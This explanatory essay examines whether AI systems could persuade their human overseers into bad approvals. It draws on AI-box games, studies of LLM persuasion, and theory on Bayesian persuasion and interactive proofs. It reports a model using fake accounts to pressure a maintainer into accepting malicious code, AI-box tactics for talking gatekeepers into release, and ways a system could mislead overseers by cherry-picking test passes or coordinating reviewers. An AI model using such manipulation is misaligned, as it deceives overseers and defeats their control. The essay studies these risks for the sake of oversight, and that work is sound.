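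Tuxedage changed the rules to stop gatekeepers from ignoring the conversation. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper could read other websites and type "k" after every message. Tuxedage required a proper reply and counted leaving early as a win for the AI player. One critic pointed out that a gatekeeper leaving early would show only that unpleasant people can drive others out of a conversation.

Before beating SoundLogic, Tuxedage researched his opponent's moral views and personality, partly from other people. He also wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, though he expected to have time for only seven or eight. He relied on rapid arguments that left SoundLogic little time to think. SoundLogic had won all his earlier games as gatekeeper.

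Three weeks later, Tuxedage reported losing to two gatekeepers, Alexei and one who stayed anonymous. Alexei had worried that the AI player could invent convenient facts, so he negotiated the right to decide what was true in the story. If the AI player argued that people were dying every day the AI stayed confined, Alexei could reply that nobody dies in this world. The anonymous gatekeeper knew from Tuxedage's earlier reports that he relied on a script, and used deceptive tactics of his own to disrupt it. After further games, Tuxedage gave his record as three wins and three losses, which matches his reports only if he left out the game he won as gatekeeper.

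Other AI players have also won. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the forum where most of these reports appeared, Justin Corwin played 26 games and got out in many but not all of them. Corwin set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's subjects had come to him. In 2015 a forum user, pinkgothic, reported winning as the AI in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* and published the log. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, from early 2024, describes a gatekeeper who gave in to a housemate after about four hours, having at first dismissed the challenge because losing seemed impossible.

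### What the wins and losses can show

Unless several players lied, the games show that a human can talk round at least a few people who have firmly decided to refuse. They also give some reason to distrust people's forecasts of their own resistance. SoundLogic had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1%, then raised it to 10% after hearing about his previous games. Alexei gave him a 2% chance and won, but said he had come close to losing more than once. He concluded that failing to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are. Asking an overseer whether she feels able to resist an AI is therefore a weak safety test.

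But we cannot estimate a success rate from these games. Yudkowsky's three wins in five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% (a 95% confidence interval), even if his opponents had been a random sample. They were not, because his policy was to play only people who advocated keeping an AI in a box and said they could not imagine being persuaded, though he relaxed it for the later games. Tuxedage chose some opponents by how much they would pay. One commenter on the 2024 game, who had won a game as gatekeeper and never written it up, suspected that uneventful games tend to go unreported. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

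The experiments give little support to the strong version of the objection, since many gatekeepers held out, although their opponents were only human. Even the gatekeepers who gave in were not always persuaded for long, but a later change of mind would not help if the AI had already been released. Shulman still favoured boxing an AI in some circumstances. Asked later whether he stood by his decision, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought he didn't, and described it as a "phase" that Tuxedage had induced.

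The conditions of the game distort the results in both directions. A gatekeeper who knows that the other player is human has little to fear from giving in. A real overseer also wouldn't normally have to listen for two hours or believe every test result the AI reported. Another commenter on the 2024 game compared it to the daily contact between prisoners and guards, who almost never let anyone out. Guards have colleagues and supervisors, and they can end a conversation. But the losing gatekeeper in that game pointed out that a human player gets only a few hours, while a real AI might talk to its guards every working day and would be much cleverer.

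Under the rule about voluntary release, some failures that would matter in practice also count as wins for the gatekeeper. In one such game, the AI player obtained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and constant video from people's phones. It also got nanobots it had designed released into the atmosphere, after the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers had checked them. The gatekeeper officially won because nobody had agreed to let the AI out, but an overseer who approved those requests would have failed badly. Step 31 was a request of the same kind.

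Some forum users think the exact rate hardly matters. One argued that if an AI has even a 1% chance of persuading its gatekeeper, no set of other safeguards can be more than 99% reliable, because the gatekeeper could be persuaded to switch them off. Shulman replied that other measures can reduce the risk by discouraging the attempt, just as a prisoner who faces death for a failed escape will seldom try one with a 1% chance of success. The first user answered that prisoners with nothing better to hope for do try. The argument for a minimum risk of 1% depends on one person being able to switch off every safeguard, as the gatekeeper can in the game, but a company need not arrange its safeguards that way.

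### Secrecy and its critics

On 9 July 2002, Yudkowsky told a fellow member of the mailing list why he would not publish the first two conversations. He expected readers to say that what they read wouldn't have convinced them, and he thought they would find it harder to reason themselves into thinking they were safe if they didn't know what had happened. His reasoning has some merit, because an argument fitted to one person may look weak to everyone else. He has revealed only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

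Critics complain that secrecy makes a reported win weak evidence. A gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or agreed to fake a loss to make people worry about AI. Yudkowsky's two expensive defeats are hard to explain if he was colluding with gatekeepers. It is harder to dismiss some readers' guess that he won by pointing out that a public report of his escape would make people take the danger more seriously. Readers disagree about whether this argument would break the rule against real-world considerations. If he did win that way, the result is weak evidence about a real AI, because releasing one would be a disaster rather than useful publicity.

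Outsiders can check some of this without seeing everything. Tuxedage had a previous opponent read the log of his win and confirm that Tuxedage had followed the rules. One critic proposed that a trusted reader answer a few set questions, such as whether the gatekeeper let the AI out in order to publicize AI risk. Hal Finney, an early reader of Yudkowsky's rules, suggested interviewing the gatekeeper publicly before the game, so that people could see how determined the gatekeeper was to keep the AI in the box.

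When pinkgothic published a log, the first response was much as Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter wrote that anyone worried about the AI being unfriendly would never do what this gatekeeper did. That may be the overconfidence Yudkowsky had in mind, or a fair point about a gatekeeper who did not take the danger seriously, but readers can at least argue about which because the log is public. The 2024 report gives a better reason for keeping logs private. Its writer had told the housemate things that were not fit for a public forum, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy.

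Secrecy also makes defence harder. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage thought he might well have lost without the hints in the earlier reports. A weakness is less dangerous if gatekeepers can learn to recognise it, so overseers would want to practise on the best attacks anyone has found.

### A game that can end after one sentence

Yudkowsky later proposed a version in which the gatekeeper doesn't have to listen. The gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends in advance that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can prepare one sentence to send first. Yudkowsky thought he had a decent chance of winning against a gatekeeper who believes they could contain a superhuman AI, if the stakes were large enough to make him play again. He had not tried it, and Shulman expected him to do worse than he estimated.

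One commenter found that the chat system limited messages to roughly four tweets of the time, and suspected that this was too short for superintelligence to help enough. The commenter argued that some threshold length must exist, because even the most convincing single character would not convince anyone of much. This is plainly right for one character, since a keyboard offers only about a hundred and a gatekeeper could check them all before the game and see that none works. But nobody can check every possible message of four tweets, and the threshold could be well above or below that length.

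The same commenter thought the gatekeeper would most likely lose out of curiosity about what the AI would say next. If the first sentence persuades the gatekeeper to read a second, they are back in something like the original game. Others replied that the gatekeeper should use a script that destroys the AI automatically. That would certainly work, but people have no reason to build an AI if they never intend to read anything it writes. The one-sentence game is safe because it gives up nearly all of the AI's usefulness, whereas an overseer has to read enough to get some work out of the system.

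### Releasing a system and rating its answers

A commenter on the 2024 game thought it was still relevant to AI companies because, in part of their safety screening, people read a model's output and decide whether to approve it for release. The commenter suspected that many employees overestimate their resistance to persuasion. The comparison is reasonable, though a company can require several people to agree and can run tests whose results the model cannot make up.

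A gatekeeper's best defence is to ignore every argument and keep saying no, which does not work for people who rate answers during training. A rater who gave every answer the lowest score would be equally safe from persuasion, but the system would learn nothing from the scores. Raters who compare pairs of answers have to prefer one of them, and neither choice is forbidden in the way that releasing the AI is.

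Training can also exploit effects far too small to win a box game. In the standard model of such comparisons, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the scores that the training process learns to assign to the two answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a flattering tone raises the chance that raters choose the first from 50% to 55%. The learned scores will then differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favour of flattery. Over 10,000 such comparisons, the flattering answer would win about 500 more times than it should, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 50. Training would pick up the difference easily and push the system towards flattery. A persuader who moved gatekeepers by five percentage points would lose nearly every box game.

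Mistakes in rating are easier to undo than the release of an AI, however. If SoundLogic had been rating answers, somebody could have asked him again a week later, once the "phase" had passed, and thrown out the old rating. A released AI may prevent any such correction. A box game therefore tests whether one conversation can produce one irreversible mistake, while the main risk in a training scheme is small errors in the same direction. Holding out for two hours is poor evidence that someone would be a reliable rater, and giving in does not show that their ratings would be worthless.

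### Language models in the AI's role

Nobody appears to have published a controlled AI-box game with a language model as the AI. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, write that researchers have acknowledged this kind of threat but not yet studied it systematically. They point out that the threat is no longer hypothetical, because during an evaluation Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people on an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The model was seeking approval from people who were not playing a game.

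*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the closest controlled trials. They randomly assigned people to chat with an AI or a human persuader, and compared them with people who had a neutral conversation. The trials avoid the self-selection and tiny samples of the box games, but the participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI, and they were not guarding anything.

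A proper box experiment would use random assignment and a gatekeeper who has something to lose by letting the AI out. Yudkowsky's original page suggested some useful variants. In one, the AI has to persuade a majority of a committee. In another, a third party reads the chat and decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a Trojan horse. He left these for others to try because he did not have the time.

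## How persuasive AI systems have proved to be

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful measurement of AI persuasion to date, from the controlled trials that came closest to a box experiment. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations, and registered their designs before collecting data. In the first three, a paid online participant rated a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. The participant then exchanged typed messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the policy again. An effect of 10 points means that average ratings ended 10 points nearer the persuader's side than those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

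### Against champion debaters and canvassers

The researchers took several steps to help the humans win. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The other human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

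| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift (points) | Lead of the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | none | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The unrestricted AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, moved people by about 13 or 14 points. The highest estimate for any single human in the first two experiments was 9.9 points. Coaching made the debaters write more and cite more facts, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

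The typed format suited the AI. Its replies came almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The software also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive face to face, and that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts.

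In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. In the June 2026 version of the paper, people who had talked to the AI gave on average 17.2 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. This result is more interesting than another opinion rating because it measures behaviour, but each listener had at most £1 to lose.

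The revised version, from November 2026, adds a follow-up survey some months later, by which time the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effects had faded too. When the listeners in the donation experiment received a new £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated. This fading limits how much a single conversation can change public opinion, but it doesn't help when the listener has already made an irreversible decision, as in the box games.

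### What makes a model more persuasive

The AI only tied with humans when slowed to their speed, which suggests that it won largely by saying more. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in average effect. But there were only a few groups, and those that made more claims also wrote more in general, so the claims themselves may explain only part of the effect.

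A larger study from the year before, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. The researchers had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training and instructions to see which affected persuasion. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It gained 2.3 points over telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points, which supports doubts about the power of tailored messages more than fears of it.

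Using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Overseers therefore can't judge a system's persuasiveness from its size.

The researchers also tested a mild form of the search that worries Yudkowsky. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change a listener's mind, had the persuading model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

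Twelve candidate replies is a very small search. If the persuasiveness of candidates followed a bell curve and the predictions stayed equally good, choosing the best of 1,000 would roughly double the gain from choosing the best of 12, and choosing the best of a million would triple it, which are modest increases for such larger searches. But Yudkowsky expects listeners' errors to be far less regular than a bell curve, and an experiment with 12 candidates can't show whether he is right.

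Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. The researchers' automated checks rated about 81% of all the models' claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on facts. However, the false claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model pressed for more facts runs out of accurate ones.

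Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. Each conversation contained about 22 factual claims, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. A listener who checked five claims at random would have a better than 80% chance of finding a false one. Participants in a short chat had little reason to check, but checking is an overseer's job. An overseer would lose this advantage if the system made only claims that were true but misleading, like everything the engineer heard about the backup.

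### Steering people to wrong answers

Experiments on questions with right answers are more relevant to oversight than experiments on political opinion, because an overseer's question usually has a right answer. In an experiment on political opinion, someone who warms to the monarchy after a conversation has not made a mistake.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers to ten two-option quiz questions. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, but they were not allowed to look anything up.

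People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Their score fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, so Claude's arguments reduced the number of correct answers by about a fifth. When Claude argued for the right answer, the score rose to 82.4%.

The revised version of the paper qualifies the result. In an added experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, although it was still better at misleading people. The comparison is a little loose because the human persuaders came from the first experiment. Claude's advantage also shrank over time. At first, people followed its suggestions about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the humans', but the gap narrowed by about a point with each question.

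People seem to have become warier of Claude after catching it in an error. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference, which suggests the gap isn't only because people who catch errors are harder to persuade. An easy precaution for oversight might be to mix in questions whose answers the overseer already knows. This works only if the system misleads people on those questions too, and the politician in the earlier story trusted his AI because it had a good record on everything he could check.

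The investment experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) is closer still to an overseer's decision. Each participant decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Someone who invests all 100 units each period keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units' worth of each payment in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second, but the first fund is better for payments below about 67 units. One fund was therefore always worse, whatever the market did, but people had to do a small calculation to see which.

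Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. That rose to 87% when a chatbot recommended it and fell to 34% when the same chatbot promoted the worse fund. The researchers had told the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which fund to promote, but had given it no arguments or tactics. Human advisers with a commission at stake were less effective, and 49% of participants still chose the better fund when these advisers promoted the worse one. With a smaller group of people who reported working as financial advisers, 38% did, which is not significantly different from the chatbot's result.

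In another version, the researchers told participants that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank could earn a bonus from their choice, but this made no difference. So telling overseers that a system might have its own interests is unlikely to be enough, at least if nobody tells them what those interests are.

Competence did not protect people much either. Among participants for whom the low-percentage fund was better, 88% found it without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot argued against it. Greubel and colleagues note that some of this group may just have been following the familiar rule of avoiding a high management fee. If so, their good record did not reflect much understanding, and the same could be true of overseers with good records.

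Both experiments can also be used to estimate roughly how honest an adviser has to be to do more good than harm. If the chatbot promotes the better fund with probability r, the share of people who choose that fund is 87.2r + 34.4(1 − r) per cent, which exceeds the 63.7% without advice when r is above about 0.55. Claude's quiz results give almost the same figure. So an average person benefits from an AI that is right only somewhat more often than not, and will reasonably come to rely on it. But this calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which an overseer cannot assume when one approval in a thousand could black out a city.

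Researchers disagree on why the AI systems were more persuasive. In the quiz, extreme words such as "completely" mattered more than word count. In the fund experiment, neither the kinds of argument nor the style of language explained the gap. Limiting an AI to short replies made its political arguments less persuasive, but it may not have the same effect elsewhere.

### Outside the laboratory

In October 2026, Linch (2026) guessed in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that AI persuasion lies between the level of a median human and that of a median professional. That is lower than one might expect if AI systems out-argue champion debaters, but Linch thought the visible effects of AI persuasion in the world looked too small for anything more. Linch also thought that the donation experiment overstated its result, since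 fractions of a pound may not tell us much about real donations.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, founding ideologies and winning over whole populations, which no laboratory has tested. An AI could be better than a canvasser in a 14-minute chat and much worse at running a political movement. Linch acknowledges that the estimate rests more on a general impression of the world than on the experiments. The visible effects of AI persuasion depend on how many people try to use it as well as on how good the AI is.

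Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests greater persuasive power. OpenAI had contractors compare arguments by GPT-4o with posts from r/ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the comparison placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then ran GPT-4o on the forum itself without telling its members, and Linch reports that it reached about the 98th percentile. The two figures measure different things, so part of the apparent rise may not be real. The AI's accounts in the Zurich study also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. No ethics board should allow such a study, but it may be a fair guide to how an unscrupulous system would behave.

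A likely reason for the gap is that the political experiments paid people to pay attention throughout a long and fairly demanding conversation. Both Hackenburg papers express doubt that many people would do this voluntarily. Unlike most voters, an overseer can't close the window, because the job is to read what the system writes. In this respect, oversight is more like the experiments than like an election, so the weak effects of AI on public life should not reassure overseers very much.

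In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The model used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. A single failed or harmless attempt can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a model may try to pressure someone this way even when no one has asked it to persuade anyone.

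### From a few points to a bad approval

The effect of a 12-point shift on an overseer's decision to approve or reject a plan depends on her initial confidence in it. Suppose, for illustration, that overseers approve a plan when their confidence in it is above 50 out of 100, and that their confidence follows a bell curve. If confidence in a doubtful plan averages 35, with a standard deviation of 20, a 12-point upward shift raises the approval rate from 23% to 44%. If confidence in a terrible plan averages 15, with a standard deviation of 10, the same shift raises the approval rate from about 1 in 4,300 to about 1 in 93.

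Most overseers still reject the terrible plan, though the system would again have better odds if it could try repeatedly or choose its reviewers. The calculation also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. An average shift of 12 points could equally come from a few people who changed their minds completely and many who didn't move at all, in which case more overseers would approve a terrible plan than the calculation suggests.

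A trained overseer would have several advantages over the people in these experiments. She knows the subject, and in the political trials the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), though those figures measure the AI's lead rather than its total effect. She also has time to check what the AI tells her. Nearly all these conversations lasted minutes, and the quiz takers couldn't look anything up, whereas the engineer could have had somebody start the backup and time it.

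She also has more to lose. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost a participant less than nine pence on average, going by the stated fees and returns. So Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about testing persuasion when nothing is at stake applies almost as well to this experiment as to the political ones, even though it paid people for good choices. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could talk half of all competent investors into ruining themselves. But higher stakes make people check more only when they suspect that something is wrong, and nothing about step 31 looked wrong.

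Colleagues may help an overseer most. Every listener in these experiments faced the persuader alone, with no one to point out what it had left out, as an opponent would in debate. A second reviewer would be better placed to help if they hadn't already read the system's argument. The overseer would also have to know that her colleagues are real, which the maintainer in July could not assume.

These results don't support the strong version of the objection. When a chatbot argued for the worse fund, a third of investors still chose the better one, and most quiz takers resisted Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, raising the average shift from 12 points to 50 would take about 24 such increases, which is unrealistic. But extrapolating a straight line that far is unreliable, and better training methods might produce the same shift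 with less computing power.

The weak version of the objection requires much less, and the evidence for the easier half of it is already fairly strong. Ordinary commercial models, with no special training in persuasion, led many people who wanted the right answer to choose the wrong one. Nobody knows how far this rate would fall for trained reviewers who can run their own tests and consult each other, but it would have to fall a long way before their approval alone was a safe basis for running a power grid.

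## Ways of judging that limit any persuader

The listeners in these experiments could judge however they liked, and most probably went by how convincing the conversation felt. A listener who follows a stricter rule can limit how much any speaker can persuade them. Economists have worked out the limit for a listener who knows how the speaker selects evidence, and computer scientists have worked out another for a listener who asks random questions that a liar can't predict. Neither limit depends on the speaker's intelligence, so both apply even to a system of unlimited ability.

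### A listener who knows how the speaker selects evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if hers reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

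If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, an investigation that always found the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge can work out that a defendant it points to is guilty with probability 0.5, so she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

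No prosecutor could get more than 60. The judge revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and somebody who does this cannot expect the evidence to push her in a particular direction. If she knew in advance that the report would leave her more confident on average, she should be more confident already. Her average belief after the report therefore equals her belief before it, p. Suppose that she acts only when her belief is at least t, and that this happens with probability A. Her belief is at least t in those cases and at least zero in all the others, so

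p ≥ t × A, which means that A ≤ p / t.

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the limit is 0.6.

An overseer can tighten the limit by starting out sceptical and requiring high confidence before she approves a plan. If she initially thinks a plan is safe with probability 0.10 and approves only at 0.95, she approves at most 0.10/0.95 of plans, or about 10.5%. Perfectly honest reports would get 10% of plans approved, so the best persuader gains about half a percentage point. At most 5% of the plans she approves are unsafe, and 90% of all plans are unsafe, so an unsafe plan has at most a 0.105 × 0.05 / 0.9 chance of approval, or about 1 in 171.

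Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker who can lie or hide results gains no more than one who must report truthfully, provided that the listener understands what the speaker is doing. Under that condition, the limit holds even without the prosecutor's legal duty to report everything. They exclude payments and anything else that changes what the listener stands to gain or lose, so the limit doesn't cover bribes and threats, which count as persuasion in the strong version of the objection.

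The limit also doesn't make oversight useful. After the investigation, the judge decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, but she would have done equally well by acquitting everybody without listening. Similarly, the overseer's threshold of 0.95 makes sense if approving an unsafe plan is 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. At that ratio, if she faces the best persuader, the harm from the few unsafe plans she approves exactly cancels out the benefit of the safe ones, so she does only as well as if she had thrown the report away.

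The limit protects only people who would otherwise refuse. After 200 good plans, the rule of succession gives the engineer a probability of about 0.995 that the next one is good, so she would approve step 31 without hearing any argument for it.

### Listeners who take evidence at face value

Real listeners often don't know how the speaker selected the evidence, or don't think about it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Silence was therefore a bad sign, but many listeners were not suspicious enough of it unless they got repeated feedback. Feedback might also help overseers, who could practise on cases where somebody later tells them what the system left out.

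A made-up example shows that the limit can fail completely. Suppose a safe plan passes a type of simulated test 60% of the time and an unsafe plan passes 40% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the plan is safe by 1.5. An overseer who starts with a 0.10 probability that the plan is safe, and approves it at 0.95, needs to see 13 passes. The system keeps testing until it has 13 passes and reports only those. An unsafe plan reaches 13 passes after about 33 tests on average, so the overseer eventually approves every unsafe plan, although everything she reads is true. If she knew what the system was doing, she would learn nothing from the 13 passes and would ask how many tests it had run.

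Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studied listeners like this one. The speaker chooses which facts to show the listener from a stock of true ones, and the listener updates on them without considering why the speaker chose them. Forty facts allow about a trillion selections. Wojtowicz proved that deciding whether any selection would raise the listener's belief above a given level is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method finds them quickly in every case.

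An overseer who takes facts at face value is therefore more vulnerable to a more capable system, which can find persuasive selections of facts that a person would miss. The difficulty of finding them applies to the worst cases, though. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, and it was trivial in the example with the tests. It is also possible that no selection of the available facts would be persuasive enough.

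A listener can do even worse by treating related messages as independent. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that a speaker with enough messages can bring such a listener to almost any belief, whatever the truth, with a probability close to 100%.

The example with ten messages also applies to oversight. Suppose ten reviewers assess a plan that the overseer thinks is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer is right 60% of the time, but the system controls when their mistakes coincide. If the plan is unsafe, then two times out of three exactly six reviewers call it safe, and otherwise all ten call it unsafe. Each reviewer is still right 60% of the time (2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3). An overseer who treats the ten votes as independent evidence will see six favourable votes and think the plan is safe with probability 0.69. The system does the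 reverse with safe plans, so she leans towards the wrong answer two times in three. With a single reviewer, the system could push her that far in the wrong direction only one time in three.

If she understood the arrangement, she could tell from the number of votes whether the plan is safe, because six reviewers call a plan safe only when it is unsafe. Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, since their speaker controls every message and their listener never notices that the messages are connected. But an overseer makes a mild version of the same mistake when she treats ten copies of one model as independent reviewers, as does a software maintainer who mistakes several fake accounts for different people.

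Some biases are less dangerous. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) considers a listener whose beliefs are distorted in a simple, linear way, and proves that persuasion still leaves her no worse off on average than hearing nothing. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the listener misjudges even a single message, and the order of the messages affects what she ends up believing, whereas order makes no difference to someone who only neglects correlation. The limit on a persuader therefore depends on which mistakes people make.

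### Adding a speaker with opposite aims

An overseer who cannot tell how one speaker selects evidence could also listen to a second speaker who wants the opposite decision. When the prosecutor's blurry investigation leads to a conviction, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, the minimum she needs to convict. A defence lawyer who can order any further test will choose one that usually lowers that probability slightly, which turns most of those convictions into acquittals. The prosecutor then wants another test, and the two lawyers stop only when there is nothing left to find out.

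Competition between persuaders can inform a judge because either side can add evidence and neither can remove any. However, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition does not always bring out more information. The paper identifies a condition on the evidence available to each speaker under which competing speakers always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their goals. A defence lawyer who can run only the tests the prosecutor picked might add very little.

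Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one speaker with two competing speakers. A single speaker blurred the evidence and the listener followed the speaker's suggestion, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. Two competing speakers revealed more in total, and the one who went first blurred the evidence less. This modestly supports debate between AI systems, though debate also depends on whether the judge can follow the arguments.

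### A question that a liar can only guess at

In an interactive proof, a powerful speaker, called the prover, tries to convince a much weaker checker, who chooses questions at random. The procedure needs no opponent, and it is sound if the checker has only a small, known probability of accepting a false claim.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson give an example about graphs in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same shape (are "isomorphic") if renaming the dots of one can turn it into the other. Suppose a system claims that two graphs have different shapes. The checker could try every renaming, but with 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Instead, she can do the following.

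1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and sends the result to the system.
3. The system tells her which graph she started from.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim. If it is right, she flips the coin again and repeats the test.

If the graphs have different shapes, a powerful enough system can always tell which one she used. If they have the same shape, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other, so what she sends contains no information about the coin. The system then has to guess, and it is right half the time. The probability that it is right in all 20 rounds is 1/2^20, slightly less than one in a million.

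More intelligence doesn't help a lying system, because the message contains no information about the coin toss. Eloquence doesn't help either, because the checker needs only one word per round and can ignore the rest. But the coin toss has to stay secret, because a system that can see it, or predict the program that simulates it, will pass every round whether or not its claim is true.

### When the checker makes mistakes

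A person running this test may copy a graph wrongly or misread an answer. Suppose each round has a further 0.1 chance of a mistake that lets a false claim through, independent of mistakes in other rounds. The system then survives one round with probability at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and 20 rounds with probability at most 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, derive a slightly better limit. They write q for the chance that a false claim passes a correctly run check, and c for the lowest chance that the person runs it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

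1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, that chance is 0.55 per round and about 1 in 156,000 after 20 rounds. Adding the two risks double-counts rounds in which the system guesses correctly and the person also makes a mistake. Their result doesn't require mistakes to be independent, only that the person has at least a 0.9 chance of running each check correctly, whatever has happened so far.

This also makes true claims more likely to be rejected. If a single failed check means rejection, a true claim's guaranteed chance of surviving 20 rounds is only 0.9^20, or about 12%. A more forgiving rule would help. If the checker runs 100 rounds and accepts the claim when at least 75 succeed, and mistakes are independent, she will judge a claim wrongly less than once in 10,000 times. But 100 rounds is tedious, and people make more mistakes when they are tired.

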